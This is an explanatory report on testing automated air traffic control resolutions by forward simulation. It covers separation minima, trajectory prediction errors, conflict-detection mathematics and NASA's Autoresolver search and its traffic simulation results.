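# Forward simulation as a safety check on AI-generated air traffic plans, and its limits when many aircraft conflict

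## Aircraft separation and the idea of testing a plan before issuing it

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and traffic moving. For most of a flight, from the climb away from one airport to the start of the descent towards the next, en-route controllers follow aircraft on a radar display and tell pilots by radio when to turn, climb, descend or change speed. Researchers are building planners, which are programs that work out such instructions. Forward simulation is a safety check on these instructions. Before an instruction reaches a pilot, a computer simulates the traffic forward in time as if the pilot had already received it, and rejects the instruction if any two aircraft come too close.

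An en-route controller is responsible for one block of airspace, called a sector, and usually shares it with a colleague. SKYbrary's *The Area Controller*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, describes the job as a loop of scanning, planning and executing. The controller looks at each aircraft for a second or two and tries to leave none unattended for more than a minute. When two flights seem likely to come too close, one controller normally works out a solution and telephones the neighbouring sectors while the other speaks to the pilots. Many flights need only a call on entering the sector and another on leaving it, and the controllers' effort goes into the flights whose paths cross.

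People still make all of these decisions. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that control-room software predicts flight paths and points out possible conflicts but does not suggest how to resolve them. The closest exception, a Eurocontrol prototype called ARGOS, had not entered operation when they wrote. In a NASA report, *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*, Wing, Lacher and colleagues (2025) also found no basis in current regulation for authorising automated separation by aircraft operators.

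### Separation minima, conflicts and losses of separation

Separation minima are the smallest distances that the rules allow between two aircraft. In most en-route airspace they are 5 nautical miles (NM, about 9 km) horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 m) vertically. Either one is enough, so an airliner 2 NM from another is still separated if it is 1,000 feet higher. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft infringe both minima at once, as SKYbrary's *Loss of Separation* (2025) explains.

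The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the American controllers' rulebook, sets the usual en-route minimum at 5 miles. The minimum rises to 10 miles at 60,000 feet and above, and can fall to 3 miles at or below 23,000 feet where radar coverage is good enough.

The radar display lags behind the aircraft, which reduces the margin that 5 NM of separation provides. *Radar Control* (2009), a training guide from the CAA, the British aviation regulator, gives the example of a radar that turns ten times a minute and so updates each aircraft's position every six seconds. In that time an aircraft at 420 knots covers about three quarters of a mile, and one climbing at 3,000 feet per minute gains 300 feet. The display can be wrong by that much just before each update, and by twice as much if the controller misses one. Two aircraft flying head-on at 420 knots each close at 14 NM a minute, so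 they cover the 5 NM between them in about 21 seconds, or between three and four turns of the radar.

A conflict is a predicted loss of separation that someone may still prevent. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* gives an example with two aircraft at the same level whose paths cross. The first is 100 NM from the crossing point and flies at 400 knots, so it will arrive in 15 minutes. The second is 120 NM from the crossing point and flies at 460 knots, so it will be only 5 NM away when the first arrives. The gap between them keeps shrinking after that. They have not lost separation yet, and a change of wind or speed might mean they never do, but the controller has to act on the forecast.

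After a loss of separation, other defences normally remain to prevent a collision. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, lists computer alerts on the ground, the controller's monitoring, collision avoidance equipment in the aircraft, and pilots looking out of the window.

### Resolutions, clearances and commitment

A resolution is a change of route, level or speed meant to remove a conflict. SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving* describes the usual ones, and each has a drawback. Moving one aircraft to another level is the standard solution for two aircraft in level flight, if a free level exists. A new heading can solve almost any conflict but usually lengthens the flight. Speed control disturbs the flight least, but it takes time to open a gap and a shift in the wind can undo it. A direct route to a later point may save distance, but it "may solve one conflict but create another at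 the same time". A secondary conflict is one that exists only because of the resolution to an earlier conflict. The risk of secondary conflicts is the main reason to test a resolution against all the traffic, not just the two aircraft that prompted it.

A resolution takes effect through a clearance, an instruction from air traffic control that authorises an aircraft to fly in a stated way. According to SKYbrary's *ATC Clearance*, the pilot reads back any level, heading or speed in it, and the controller checks the readback for mistakes. A pilot who finds the clearance unsuitable can ask for a different one. The controller can abandon a plan without consequence until the clearance is transmitted, which is the point of commitment because the plan then affects real aircraft.

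A controller can amend a clearance at any time, but aircraft take time to respond. The CAA notes that large aircraft can take many miles to complete a turn, and starting or stopping a climb also takes time. In the thin air at cruising height, the margin between flying too slowly and too fast may be so narrow that the pilot cannot manoeuvre sharply. An aircraft climbing at 3,000 feet per minute covers the vertical separation minimum in 20 seconds, and the correcting message, the readback and the pilot's reaction must all fit into that time. By then, a level or heading that was free a minute earlier may no longer be. The CAA advises controllers to manage traffic ahead of time, because instructions given in reaction to events come too late. For the same reason, flaws in a planner's clearances are easiest to correct before the clearances are issued.

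### Three layers of protection

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, divides collision prevention into three layers in the operational concept it presented to a conference in 2003. The first, strategic conflict management, involves designing airspace and routes, balancing demand against capacity, and ordering traffic flows, mostly before departure. The second, separation provision, is the tactical work of keeping aircraft apart by at least the separation minima. The third, collision avoidance, takes over when separation has failed. *Aircraft conflict resolution* (Pelegrín and Cerulli, 2024) describes the strategic layer as acting roughly hours before the flight, the tactical layer about 20 to 30 minutes before a possible conflict, and collision avoidance when danger is imminent.

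The forward check belongs to the tactical layer. Hours ahead, departure times and winds are too uncertain to test a single turn or climb. In the last seconds before a conflict, there is no time to try alternatives. In between, the computer has each aircraft's position, speed and current clearance, and the planner has time to reject several plans before it must issue one.

ICAO divides the tactical work into detecting a conflict, formulating a solution, implementing it and monitoring the result. It also says that anyone considering a new trajectory should first check it for conflicts out to some horizon, a principle that is more than twenty years old. ICAO allows a shorter horizon when the conflict is close, which is sensible but means that the most urgent clearances may be checked the least far ahead.

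The ICAO secretariat's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003) stresses that collision avoidance, the layer below tactical separation, does not count towards the level of safety required of separation provision, so a planner has to be safe enough without it.

### The check in five steps

Controllers already have a manual version. The FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools* tells American controllers to use "trial planning", when their other work permits, to evaluate solutions to predicted conflicts. The tool in SKYbrary's *Probe (What-if) Controller Tool* displays the actual and the hypothetical traffic together, so that the controller can compare them and drop the change if it causes trouble. In both cases a person has the idea and a person judges the result. With an automated planner the whole sequence runs in software, at least as far as the last step:

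1. Propose: the planner selects a resolution for a predicted conflict.
2. Simulate: a trajectory predictor, the model that computes future positions from an aircraft's state, its clearances and the wind, moves all the relevant traffic forward with the resolution included. One such run is a rollout, and the period it covers is the look-ahead time.
3. Test: the program measures the distances between aircraft throughout the rollout and looks for any pair that infringes both minima at once.
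4. Accept or reject: a rollout without a loss of separation lets the resolution through. Otherwise the planner goes back to the first step with another idea.
5. Issue: the clearance goes to the pilot, from the planner itself or from a controller who has approved it.

Suppose the planner proposes to send the faster of the two crossing aircraft down 1,000 feet. In the rollout, this removes the original conflict, but eleven minutes ahead the descended aircraft meets a third one that was already flying at the lower level. The planner rejects the descent and tries a turn instead, before any pilot has received an instruction.

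Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, summarise the idea as "simulate before you commit" for their experimental planner, Agent Mallard. They explain that this check replaces the assumption, which earlier rule-based planners mostly relied on, that a standard manoeuvre in a familiar geometry is safe. The manoeuvre is often safe for the two aircraft involved, but it can bring one of them into conflict with another aircraft further along the route.

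### Checking a decision and testing a planner

An older use of simulation in this field is to evaluate procedures and planners, rather than to check a plan before issuing it. Kent and colleagues describe a NASA program, CATS, that imitated the way controllers organise their tasks. Later NASA researchers ran such agents through large numbers of simulated situations to test how well the procedures worked in varied traffic and weather. The agents did not use these simulations to choose individual instructions. Carvell and colleagues also test planners offline. Instructors watch a planner control three half-hour simulated exercises, withheld from its developers, and grade the result much as they would grade a trainee.

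Offline simulation tests a planner on a sample of traffic before it is used, while the forward check tests one clearance against the traffic now in the sector. A planner with an excellent record in the exercises can still propose something dangerous in a situation they did not contain, and the check may stop it. But only many trials can show how often the planner will fail to find a clearance that passes. The two tests can also share a fault. Mallard's check and the half-hour exercises both run on BluebirdDT, a digital twin of British airspace (a simulation that operational data keep in step with the real system), so an error in its model of how fast aircraft climb could go undetected in both.

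### What a pass depends on

The check works only if the prediction is correct, the search finds a safe plan when one exists, and the test measures the right thing. Any one of these can fail even when the other two work.

Predictions can fail in ordinary ways. SKYbrary warns controllers to allow for an aircraft that climbs at 1,300 feet per minute after being told to climb at 1,500 or more. If the simulation assumed 1,500, the real aircraft will be 1,000 feet below the simulated one after five minutes, an error as large as the vertical separation minimum. *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers* (Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy) describes conventional medium-term conflict detection as usually deterministic, with no account of uncertainty in how the aircraft will move.

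When the search misses a good plan, the planner has nothing to issue and the aircraft keep flying towards each other. A poor search does not by itself let a bad clearance through, because any plan it finds must still pass the check.

A test that looks only for infringed minima in the expected future can pass a plan that becomes unsafe if a later instruction fails to arrive. Suppose aircraft A needs to climb to a level above aircraft B, and their routes diverge further on. In one plan described in SKYbrary, the controller clears A to 1,000 feet below B, then clears it for the rest of the climb once the two have diverged. A planner might instead clear A for the whole climb at once and schedule a turn for B a few minutes later, before the two can meet. Both plans pass in a rollout where B receives its turn on time. But if the radio fails after the first message, the controller's plan keeps A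 safely below B, while the planner's lets A climb through B's level with B still in the way. The training course behind the exercises of Carvell and colleagues teaches controllers to aim for ensured separation, in which aircraft stay apart even if no further instruction reaches them.

When several aircraft conflict, prediction, search and testing all become harder. Ten aircraft make 45 pairs, and a wrong forecast for one aircraft affects nine of them. A resolution for one pair may occupy the level that another pair needed, so the planner has to search through combinations. A plan that depends on six clearances arriving in the right order is also more likely to fail because of a lost message than a plan that depends on two. According to SKYbrary, conflicts of three or more aircraft are rare, and most can be treated as several two-aircraft conflicts that happen to coincide. Kent and colleagues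 warn that their planner, which treats conflicts two aircraft at a time, may not be able to handle dense clusters.

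## Predicting trajectories and detecting conflicts in them

The forward check relies on a trajectory predictor to forecast each aircraft's path, and a conflict test then compares the forecasts pair by pair. A wrong forecast can cause a missed alert, in which the test fails to report a conflict and the check lets a dangerous clearance through. It can also cause a false alert, in which the test reports a conflict between aircraft that would have stayed apart and the planner discards a good clearance.

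### What goes into a predictor and what comes out

The simplest predictor extends an aircraft's present speed and heading in a straight line. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes two warning functions in American control centres. Conflict Alert uses only the present speed and heading, and warns of a loss of separation two or three minutes ahead. Conflict Probe also uses the flight plan and the cleared changes to it, and predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. A forward check needs the plan and the clearances too, because a turn planned for four minutes from now has no effect on the present heading.

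*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs of BluebirdDT, the digital twin on which Agent Mallard's check runs. Surveillance data give each aircraft's position, altitude, heading and velocity about every six seconds. NATS, the company that provides en-route control over Britain, supplies the flight plans, the clearances and the agreements between sectors. Wind data come from weather forecasts, and the aircraft type determines which performance figures apply.

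The predictor uses these inputs to move the aircraft forward in small steps. Horizontally, the aircraft follows its route or assigned heading at its airspeed, with the wind added. Vertically, it moves towards its cleared level at a rate that the performance model calculates. The output is a list of future positions, each with a time. In the NASA simulation described in *Relative Significance of Trajectory Prediction Errors on an Automated Separation Assurance Algorithm* (Lauderdale, Cone and Bowe, 2011), the list held a latitude, longitude and altitude for every five seconds.

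### How BADA calculates a climb or descent

The usual performance model is the Base of Aircraft Data, or BADA, which the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol maintains. It rests on an energy balance. Thrust adds energy to the aircraft, drag removes it, and the difference changes the aircraft's height or its speed. Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas (2025), in *Probabilistic Simulation of Aircraft Descent via a Hybrid Physics-Data Approach*, give the equation:

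(T − D) · V = m · (g · dh/dt + V · dV/dt)

T is thrust, D is drag, V is true airspeed (speed through the surrounding air), m is mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is height. Solving for the rate of climb or descent, and leaving out a correction for temperature, gives:

dh/dt = f · (T − D) · V / (m · g)

The factor f sets how the energy divides between height and speed. In a descent the engines idle and drag exceeds thrust, so the vertical rate is negative.

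Suppose a 65-tonne airliner descends at a steady true airspeed of 200 metres per second (about 390 knots), so that f is 1, and drag exceeds thrust by 32,000 newtons. The equation gives a descent rate of 10 metres per second, or about 2,000 feet per minute. If the actual difference between drag and thrust is 10% larger, the aircraft descends 200 feet per minute faster than predicted.

BADA is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same trajectory. Its figures for each aircraft type reproduce nominal performance, and *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data with a Physics-Informed Machine Learning* (2026) notes that BADA alone cannot capture how much real climbs and descents vary. Mass is an obvious input to adjust, because it appears directly in the equation and controllers do not normally know it. Adjusting it works well for climbs but less well for descents.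 Hodgkin and colleagues plotted real Boeing 737-800 descents against BADA's curves for the lightest and heaviest possible aircraft, and the real flights spread more widely than the curves. Airline procedures and local airspace rules affect how pilots descend, and no choice of mass can reproduce those effects.

### Learning drag, thrust and speed from past flights

Hodgkin and colleagues kept the energy equation but replaced BADA's drag and airspeed with values learned from radar data. They used 116,066 descents by 13 aircraft types over England and Wales between July and September 2019. Aircraft report their airspeed but not their drag, so the researchers calculated the drag that would produce the observed rate of descent. They left mass and thrust at BADA's standard values, so any error in those values also affects their drag estimates.

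Each flight yields one curve of drag against height and another of airspeed against height. The researchers wrote every drag curve as an average curve plus a weighted sum of a few standard shapes:

D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

Here μ is the average, the φ terms are the shapes and the α terms are the weights, which differ from flight to flight. They treated airspeed the same way, then fitted a probability distribution to the weights. Drawing a new set of weights gives a new pair of curves, and the energy equation turns these into a complete descent. If a curve falls too far outside the range in the data, the program discards it and draws new weights. *Learning Generative Models for Climbing Aircraft from Radar Data* (2023) describes the corresponding model for climbs, which corrects thrust. BluebirdDT uses learned thrust, drag and airspeed in place of BADA's, and draws cruising speeds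 from past flights.

The learned model is much better on average. BADA's mean error in the time to reach the bottom of the descent was 166 seconds across the 13 types, against 16 to 23 seconds for the three versions of the learned model that Hodgkin and colleagues tried. These figures measure how well the model predicts the average descent, but a forward check has to predict particular aircraft. Some real 737s began their descent slowly and steepened it later, and the generated flights did not show this pattern. The researchers also set out to model only unconstrained descents, without speed instructions or a requirement to reach a level by a certain point. Controllers often impose such constraints in busy sectors.

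### The errors for a Boeing 737-800

Pepper and colleagues tested BluebirdDT on particular flights. They loaded the positions, altitudes, clearances and routes of real aircraft from the week beginning 1 July 2019. They then predicted each trajectory twice, once with the twin and once with BADA, and compared both with what the aircraft did. The twin ran in a deterministic mode that uses the average curves and gives a single forecast per aircraft. (Drawing many different forecasts is a separate use of the same model.)

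For descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common type in this airspace, the mean absolute error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute for the twin and 1,009 for BADA. The error in calibrated airspeed, which is close to the speed shown on the pilot's instruments, was 16.8 knots for the twin and 23.0 for BADA.

If they stayed constant, an error of 566 feet per minute would grow to 1,000 feet, the vertical separation minimum, in about 106 seconds, and BADA's error would do so in 59 seconds. Real errors vary during a descent and may partly cancel, and the height error stops growing once the aircraft levels off at the predicted altitude. But a descent may last for most of a ten-minute forward check, and a single forecast that one aircraft will pass 1,000 feet below another in the middle of such a descent is weak evidence that it will.

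The error in speed takes longer to matter. If ground speed were off by the same 16.8 knots, the predicted position would be off by 5 NM after about 18 minutes. In the thin air at high altitude, the same error in calibrated airspeed means a larger error in true airspeed, so the position error reaches 5 NM sooner, but the height error still becomes a problem first.

The test conditions favoured the predictor. It had the clearances from the operational record, and its wind data came from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather using observations, while a working planner would have only a forecast. The test week also fell within the three months that supplied the descent model's training data. But descent is the hardest phase of flight to predict, so predictions for level aircraft should be more accurate. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and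 fidelity*, plan to measure position errors directly as part of an assurance case for the twin.

### Testing two trajectories for a conflict

Karr and Vivona, in *Conflict Detection Using Variable Four-Dimensional Uncertainty Bounds to Control Missed Alerts*, represent the separation minima as a cylinder around each aircraft, with a radius of R (usually 5 NM) and a height of 2H (H is usually 1,000 feet). The test finds a conflict if one aircraft's predicted position lies inside the other's cylinder at the same future time.

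While both aircraft fly straight at constant speed, a short formula gives their closest approach. Let Δp be the horizontal position of the second aircraft relative to the first, and Δv its relative velocity. After a time t the separation is the length of Δp + Δv t. The square of that length is a quadratic in t, and setting its derivative to zero gives the time of closest approach:

t* = −(Δp·Δv) / |Δv|²

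The minimum distance is then:

d = |Δp + Δv t*|

A negative t* means the aircraft are already moving apart, so the present distance is the smallest. If Δv is zero, the distance never changes and the formula is unnecessary.

In SKYbrary's example of two crossing aircraft, one is 100 NM from the crossing point at 400 knots and the other is 120 NM from it at 460 knots. If their paths meet at a right angle, the aircraft are closest after 15.4 minutes, when they are 3.3 NM apart. They are at the same level, so this is a conflict.

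For aircraft at different levels the program must also know how long the horizontal infringement lasts. If d is less than R, it begins and ends at:

t = t* ± √(R² − d²) / |Δv|

In the example, the horizontal infringement lasts about 45 seconds, from 15.0 to 15.7 minutes. The vertical test works the same way in one dimension. If Δh is the difference in height and Δw the difference in vertical speed, the aircraft infringe the vertical minimum while |Δh + Δw t| is less than H. The aircraft conflict only if the horizontal and vertical infringements overlap in time within the look-ahead period.

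Suppose the second aircraft is 2,000 feet above the first at minute 14 and descending at 1,000 feet per minute. The vertical gap is below 1,000 feet from minute 15 to minute 17, which overlaps the horizontal infringement, so the aircraft lose separation. If the pilot starts the same descent a minute later, the vertical infringement begins at minute 16. By then the aircraft are more than 5 NM apart, so there is no conflict.

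### Why the time steps must be short

Some programs compare the predicted positions at fixed intervals instead of using the formula. This handles turns and changing speeds without extra mathematics, but it can miss a conflict that begins and ends between two samples. Two airliners flying head-on at 8 NM a minute each close at 16 NM a minute. They are within 5 NM of each other for 37.5 seconds, the time they take to cover a relative distance of 10 NM, 5 NM before they meet and 5 NM after.

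A test with one-minute steps can miss this. If one sample falls 30 seconds before the aircraft meet and the next 30 seconds after, the aircraft are 8 NM apart in both, even though they pass through the same point. If the timing of the samples is random relative to the encounter, one-minute steps miss it three times in eight. Samples on the minute also miss the infringement in the slower crossing example, where the aircraft are exactly 5 NM apart at minute 15 and 7.2 NM apart at minute 16.

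With six-second steps, the interval at which BluebirdDT receives radar positions, the head-on aircraft move 1.6 NM relative to each other between samples, so at least one sample falls within 0.8 NM of relative travel from their closest approach. For aircraft on opposite, parallel tracks, the test can miss a conflict only if the aircraft pass between about 4.94 and 5 NM apart. The five-second interval of Lauderdale and colleagues is slightly safer.

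Karr and Vivona combine the two methods. They space the predicted points closely enough to treat the flight between them as straight and at constant speed, with more points where an aircraft is turning or changing speed. A program can then apply the closest-approach formula to each segment, keeping t* between the segment's start and end times. This finds every conflict between the predicted paths, including those that occur between points, but the predictions themselves may still be wrong.

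### Errors of physics and errors of intent

A physics error occurs when the predictor has the right instructions for an aircraft but miscalculates how it will carry them out. For example, the aircraft's mass may be unknown, the wind data may be wrong, or the aircraft may climb at an unexpected rate. An intent error occurs when the aircraft is not following the instructions in the system. A controller may have given a clearance by radio without entering it, or the pilot may be deviating from the clearance that was entered.

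Prediction errors from wind and from unrecorded turns grow at different rates. A tailwind 20 knots stronger than forecast puts an aircraft 5 NM ahead of its predicted position after 15 minutes. An aircraft flying at 8 NM a minute that makes an unrecorded 30-degree turn is 5 NM to the side of its predicted track after 75 seconds, and better performance data cannot correct that error.

Lauderdale and colleagues compared the effects of several physical prediction errors in simulated US traffic, with every aircraft's future intent known. They ran over 9,000 flights through a conflict detector and introduced one type of error at a time into its predictions. Errors in the top of descent, the point where an aircraft leaves its cruising level, caused the most missed alerts, and errors in descent speed also caused many. Some top-of-descent errors were around 10 NM. An aircraft flying at 8 NM per minute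 covers that distance in 75 seconds, in which time it descends 2,500 feet at a rate of 2,000 feet per minute.

Wind errors caused significantly fewer missed alerts than errors in cruising speed, probably because a wrong wind shifts neighbouring aircraft in much the same way. When the predictor used a wind 25 per cent too strong, the detector missed about 8 per cent of conflicts ten minutes before the loss of separation. Thipphavong (2008) found that weight errors of up to 10 per cent did not change the performance of an automated separation system. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) points out that errors in measured position and velocity matter proportionally less for airliners than for drones, which may fly only 50 to 200 metres apart.

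A common safeguard is to test for more separation than the legal minimum. In the wind case, requiring an extra 2 NM cut missed alerts from about 8 per cent to under 2 per cent. But extra horizontal distance did not work well against the descent errors that caused most of the problems. Karr and Vivona instead surround each predicted trajectory with a region of uncertainty whose height, width and timing can vary along the route. For example, the region can extend downwards just before the expected top of descent and shrink again once the aircraft should be level. If the aircraft stay inside their regions, the method misses no conflicts, but larger regions produce more false alerts. Karr and Vivona do not account for changes of intent, such as a new manoeuvre by the pilot.

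In *Automated Separation Assurance in the Presence of Uncertainty*, McNally and Thipphavong measured how prediction errors affected a complete automated system, using simulations that started from real Fort Worth traffic. The system scored 90 per cent on their measure of separation performance with prediction errors and 99 per cent without them. It fell short even though it used wide margins, looking for conflicts within 8 NM and, for climbing or descending aircraft, 1,500 feet. Late detections caused by wrong climb predictions were the largest source of losses of separation. The simulation removed the original controllers' turns and level changes, and the aircraft followed the system's instructions automatically, so the results provide little evidence about errors of intent.

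Keane and colleagues describe errors of intent that begin as data errors. The operational system may by default record "descend when ready" as "descend now". A simulated aircraft then descends immediately while the real one stays level. For historical data, the team uses radar to see how long the pilot waited and corrects the label. A live check cannot do this, because the wait has not happened yet. BluebirdDT also treats an instruction to fly at or above a certain speed as one to fly at exactly that speed.

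### Missed and false alerts in operational conflict probes

Conflict probes in control rooms face both kinds of error at once, but their mistakes are hard to measure because controllers prevent nearly all conflicts, leaving too few real ones in recorded traffic to test against. In *Functional Performance Assessment of the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET)*, Rozen (2001) instead measured how far aircraft strayed from URET's predictions and calculated how often errors of that size would produce a wrong alert. URET was in daily use at the Indianapolis and Memphis centres.

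The chance of a false alert was about 50 per cent for two aircraft that would pass just over 5 NM apart and about 1 per cent for two that would pass 15 NM apart. The chance that URET would still have given no alert five minutes beforehand was about 6 per cent for two aircraft that would pass exactly 5 NM apart and about 0.5 per cent for aircraft on course to meet, the most dangerous case. These rates cover only horizontal errors, and Rozen excluded some flights with very large errors, including aircraft that flew a holding pattern.

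Rein and colleagues analysed tests of a later American probe in which FAA engineers shifted recorded flights in time to create artificial conflicts. In Washington traffic, with the settings then in use, there were about nine false alerts for every true one. The best experimental settings reduced this to about four. This ratio is not comparable with Rozen's 50 per cent, which is the chance of an alert for a pair at one distance. Far more pairs pass safely than come into conflict, so most alerts can be false even when the false-alert rate per pair is low.

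The Chicago tests come closest to isolating errors of intent. The engineers scored the probe with and without encounters in which an aircraft was well off the route in the system. Leaving these out cut the false-alarm rate from 12.6 to 5.3 per cent and raised the share of conflicts detected from 93.9 to 98.9 per cent. Whether the cause is an unrecorded clearance, a detour around a storm or something else, such an aircraft is no longer flying the route in the computer. Excluding these encounters improved the score but not the probe's handling of those aircraft, which a controller or an automated planner must still keep separated.

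None of these studies sorts a working probe's alerts by cause, so they do not settle which kind of error does more harm. In the simulations, errors in climbs and descents are the main problem when intent is known. The Chicago figures suggest that, in real traffic, wrong routes account for much of the false-alarm rate and most of the missed conflicts. Rozen also says that the results depend particularly strongly on how much clearance data controllers enter. An automated planner could remove one source of these errors by recording its own clearances as it issues them. It would still depend on neighbouring sectors' records and on pilots following their clearances.

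## Testing a resolution against all other traffic

The forward check compares the changed trajectory with those of all other aircraft to catch secondary conflicts. The new trajectory must stay clear of them for a set time, called the conflict-free period. If the check leaves out an aircraft or stops too early, it can pass a resolution it should have rejected.

### A descent that creates a second conflict

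Suppose aircraft A and B are flying towards each other at the same level, each at 8 nautical miles a minute. With coordinates in nautical miles, A starts at (0, 0) and flies east, while B starts at (80, 0) and flies west, so they will meet after 5 minutes. The planner proposes that A descend 1,000 feet and stay at the new level. The descent takes half a minute at 2,000 feet per minute and removes the conflict with B.

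A third aircraft, C, is already flying north at the lower level, also at 8 NM a minute, from (72, −72). Without the descent, A would pass 1,000 feet above C, but with it both aircraft reach (72, 0) at the same level after 9 minutes. Their paths cross at a right angle, so their relative speed is 8√2, or about 11.3 NM a minute. They come within 5 NM of each other about 8.6 minutes from the start, which is 0.44 minutes (5 divided by 11.3) before they meet.

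A test that compares A only with B passes the descent at any look-ahead time. A test against all traffic with 8 minutes' look-ahead also passes it, because A and C are still 11.3 NM apart when the rollout ends. With 10 minutes' look-ahead, the same test detects the loss of separation and rejects the descent.

The mistake in the 8-minute test is not immediately dangerous. If the computer repeats the test about half a minute later, it detects the conflict with C with 8 minutes left to resolve it. But by then the pilot of A already has the clearance, so the planner has to issue another one, to A or to C. In busy airspace, that may cause a conflict with a fourth aircraft.

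Testing a new trajectory against all other traffic takes little computation when only that trajectory has changed. Thirty aircraft make 435 pairs, but a new path for A needs only 29 comparisons if the program has already tested the others against each other. Making sure the list of aircraft is complete is harder. C starts about 100 NM from A and may well be in another sector, so a check limited to the planner's own sector could miss it.

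### How the Autoresolver builds and tests a trial

NASA's Autoresolver searches for resolutions by running this test on one candidate after another. *Automated Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control* (Erzberger, 2006) describes the original version, which was meant for a future system in which a ground computer would send resolutions to aircraft by data link without a controller's approval. For most conflicts, the program starts work 8 minutes before the predicted loss of separation and requires the new trajectory to be free of conflicts for 12 minutes.

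The program first classifies the conflict by type, such as two cruising aircraft or a climbing aircraft and a cruising one. The type determines which aircraft should preferably move, which manoeuvres to try and in what order. For two cruising aircraft that are not following each other, the program first tries moving the preferred aircraft up by one or two levels, then down by one to three. It then tries the same five changes for the other aircraft. Next it tries up to 32 sideways detours for each aircraft, then six speed changes for each, for at most 86 trials in total. Within each group it generally tries the smallest deviation first.

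For each trial, the program generates a simplified manoeuvre that includes a return to the original route or level. A cruising aircraft that descends to avoid another starts to climb back about a minute after the two have regained separation. In the example, A would begin its climb after 6.3 minutes and be back above C's level well before reaching C. This temporary descent would pass the 12-minute test, which the permanent one fails because A stays at C's level.

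The detours, which Erzberger calls path stretches, consist of one leg away from the route and another back to it. The program chooses a delay, converts it into extra distance and calculates how long the first leg must be:

L = δ(R + δ/2) / (δ + R(1 − cos ψ))

R is the direct distance to the point where the aircraft rejoins its route, δ is the extra distance and ψ is the angle between the first leg and the direct line. Suppose R is 80 NM and an aircraft flying 8 NM a minute needs to lose one minute, so δ is 8 NM. It can fly 36 NM at an angle of 30 degrees before turning back, 21 NM at 45 degrees or 14 NM at 60 degrees. Each path delays the aircraft by one minute, but they pass through different airspace, so one path may avoid a third aircraft that blocks another path. For a fixed delay, the possible turning points form an ellipse.

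A trajectory predictor then turns the sketch into a full predicted flight. This can fail, for example if the trial requires an aircraft to climb above its ceiling. If the prediction succeeds, a conflict detector compares the result with the trajectories of all other aircraft in the airspace of interest. The original conflict also needs retesting, because the sketch relies on approximations and the full trajectory may not remove it. A path stretch, for instance, guarantees a delay but not a particular distance from the other aircraft.

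Erzberger uses "secondary conflict" more broadly than this report does, to also cover a conflict with a third aircraft that already existed further along the original route. The detector rejects a trial for either kind of conflict, since avoiding B is of limited use if A then continues into another conflict.

When a trial fails, the program moves to the next one, skipping any that would fail for the same reason. For example, if the aircraft would conflict with another while climbing to a higher level, the program doesn't try the levels above that. When at least one of the two aircraft is not arriving at an airport, the search generally takes fewer than five trials.

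### What happens when no trial passes

If every resolution on the list fails, the program waits until the loss of separation is 2 minutes closer and tries again. It repeats this until only 1 to 2 minutes remain. Waiting gives the traffic time to change but removes options. Erzberger notes that speed changes become increasingly ineffective when less than 6 minutes remain, except for some conflicts between aircraft following each other.

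On the last attempt the program cuts the required conflict-free period from 12 minutes to 5. This makes a plan easier to find, because conflicts after the fifth minute no longer rule it out. A 5-minute test would pass A's permanent descent with C still more than 40 NM away. Accepting a later conflict to prevent one a minute away is reasonable, but the planner then has to deal with the later one too. If no plan passes even the 5-minute test, the conflict goes to TSAFE, a separate program for avoiding an imminent loss of separation.

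The original Autoresolver also allows some secondary conflicts by design. When it slows a descending aircraft to keep it behind another, a third aircraft may start to catch up with the slowed one. The program issues the speed change anyway and treats the new conflict as the next one to resolve.

*Automated Conflict Resolution, Arrival Management and Weather Avoidance for ATM* (2010), by Erzberger, Lauderdale and Chu, describes a later version that looks for level, route and speed changes for both aircraft and picks the one with the least delay, instead of stopping at the first trial that passes. Sometimes the best choice is a shortcut that removes a bend in the route, which resolves the conflict and saves time. The detector adds a buffer, normally 2 NM, to the horizontal separation minimum. Extra distance beyond that buffer does not affect the choice, so the system prefers a resolution that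 clears the nearest aircraft by 8 NM to one that clears it by 20 NM if the first causes one second less delay.

### Simulation results by traffic level

Erzberger tested the original version on 24 hours of traffic in the airspace of the Cleveland control centre, one of the busiest in the United States. The simulation used flight plans recorded on 21 April 2005 and two artificially increased traffic levels. In the table, an arrival conflict is a conflict between two aircraft that are less than 20 minutes from the same arrival fix, the point where they enter the airspace around an airport.

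| | Recorded traffic | About double | About triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 7,000 | 17,800 | 26,000 |
| Conflicts detected | 830 | 3,574 | 5,963 |
| Arrival conflicts resolved | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Other conflicts resolved | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trials failed through secondary conflicts, per arrival conflict | 3.5 | 8 | 6.2 |
| Trials failed through secondary conflicts, per other conflict | 0.8 | 2 | 2.1 |
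| Average delay per arrival resolution | 76 s | 86 s | 113 s |
| Average delay per other resolution | 22 s | 25 s | 31 s |

Away from the arrival fixes, the search became harder but never failed. Secondary conflicts ruled out more trials, and the share of conflicts resolved by a change of level fell from 58 to 48 per cent as the other levels filled up. Erzberger attributes the failures, which were all in arrival conflicts, to a 5-minute limit on the delay per resolution combined with more traffic than an arrival fix could take. The simulation did not slow the flow of arrivals beforehand, so some conflicts had no solution within the limit.

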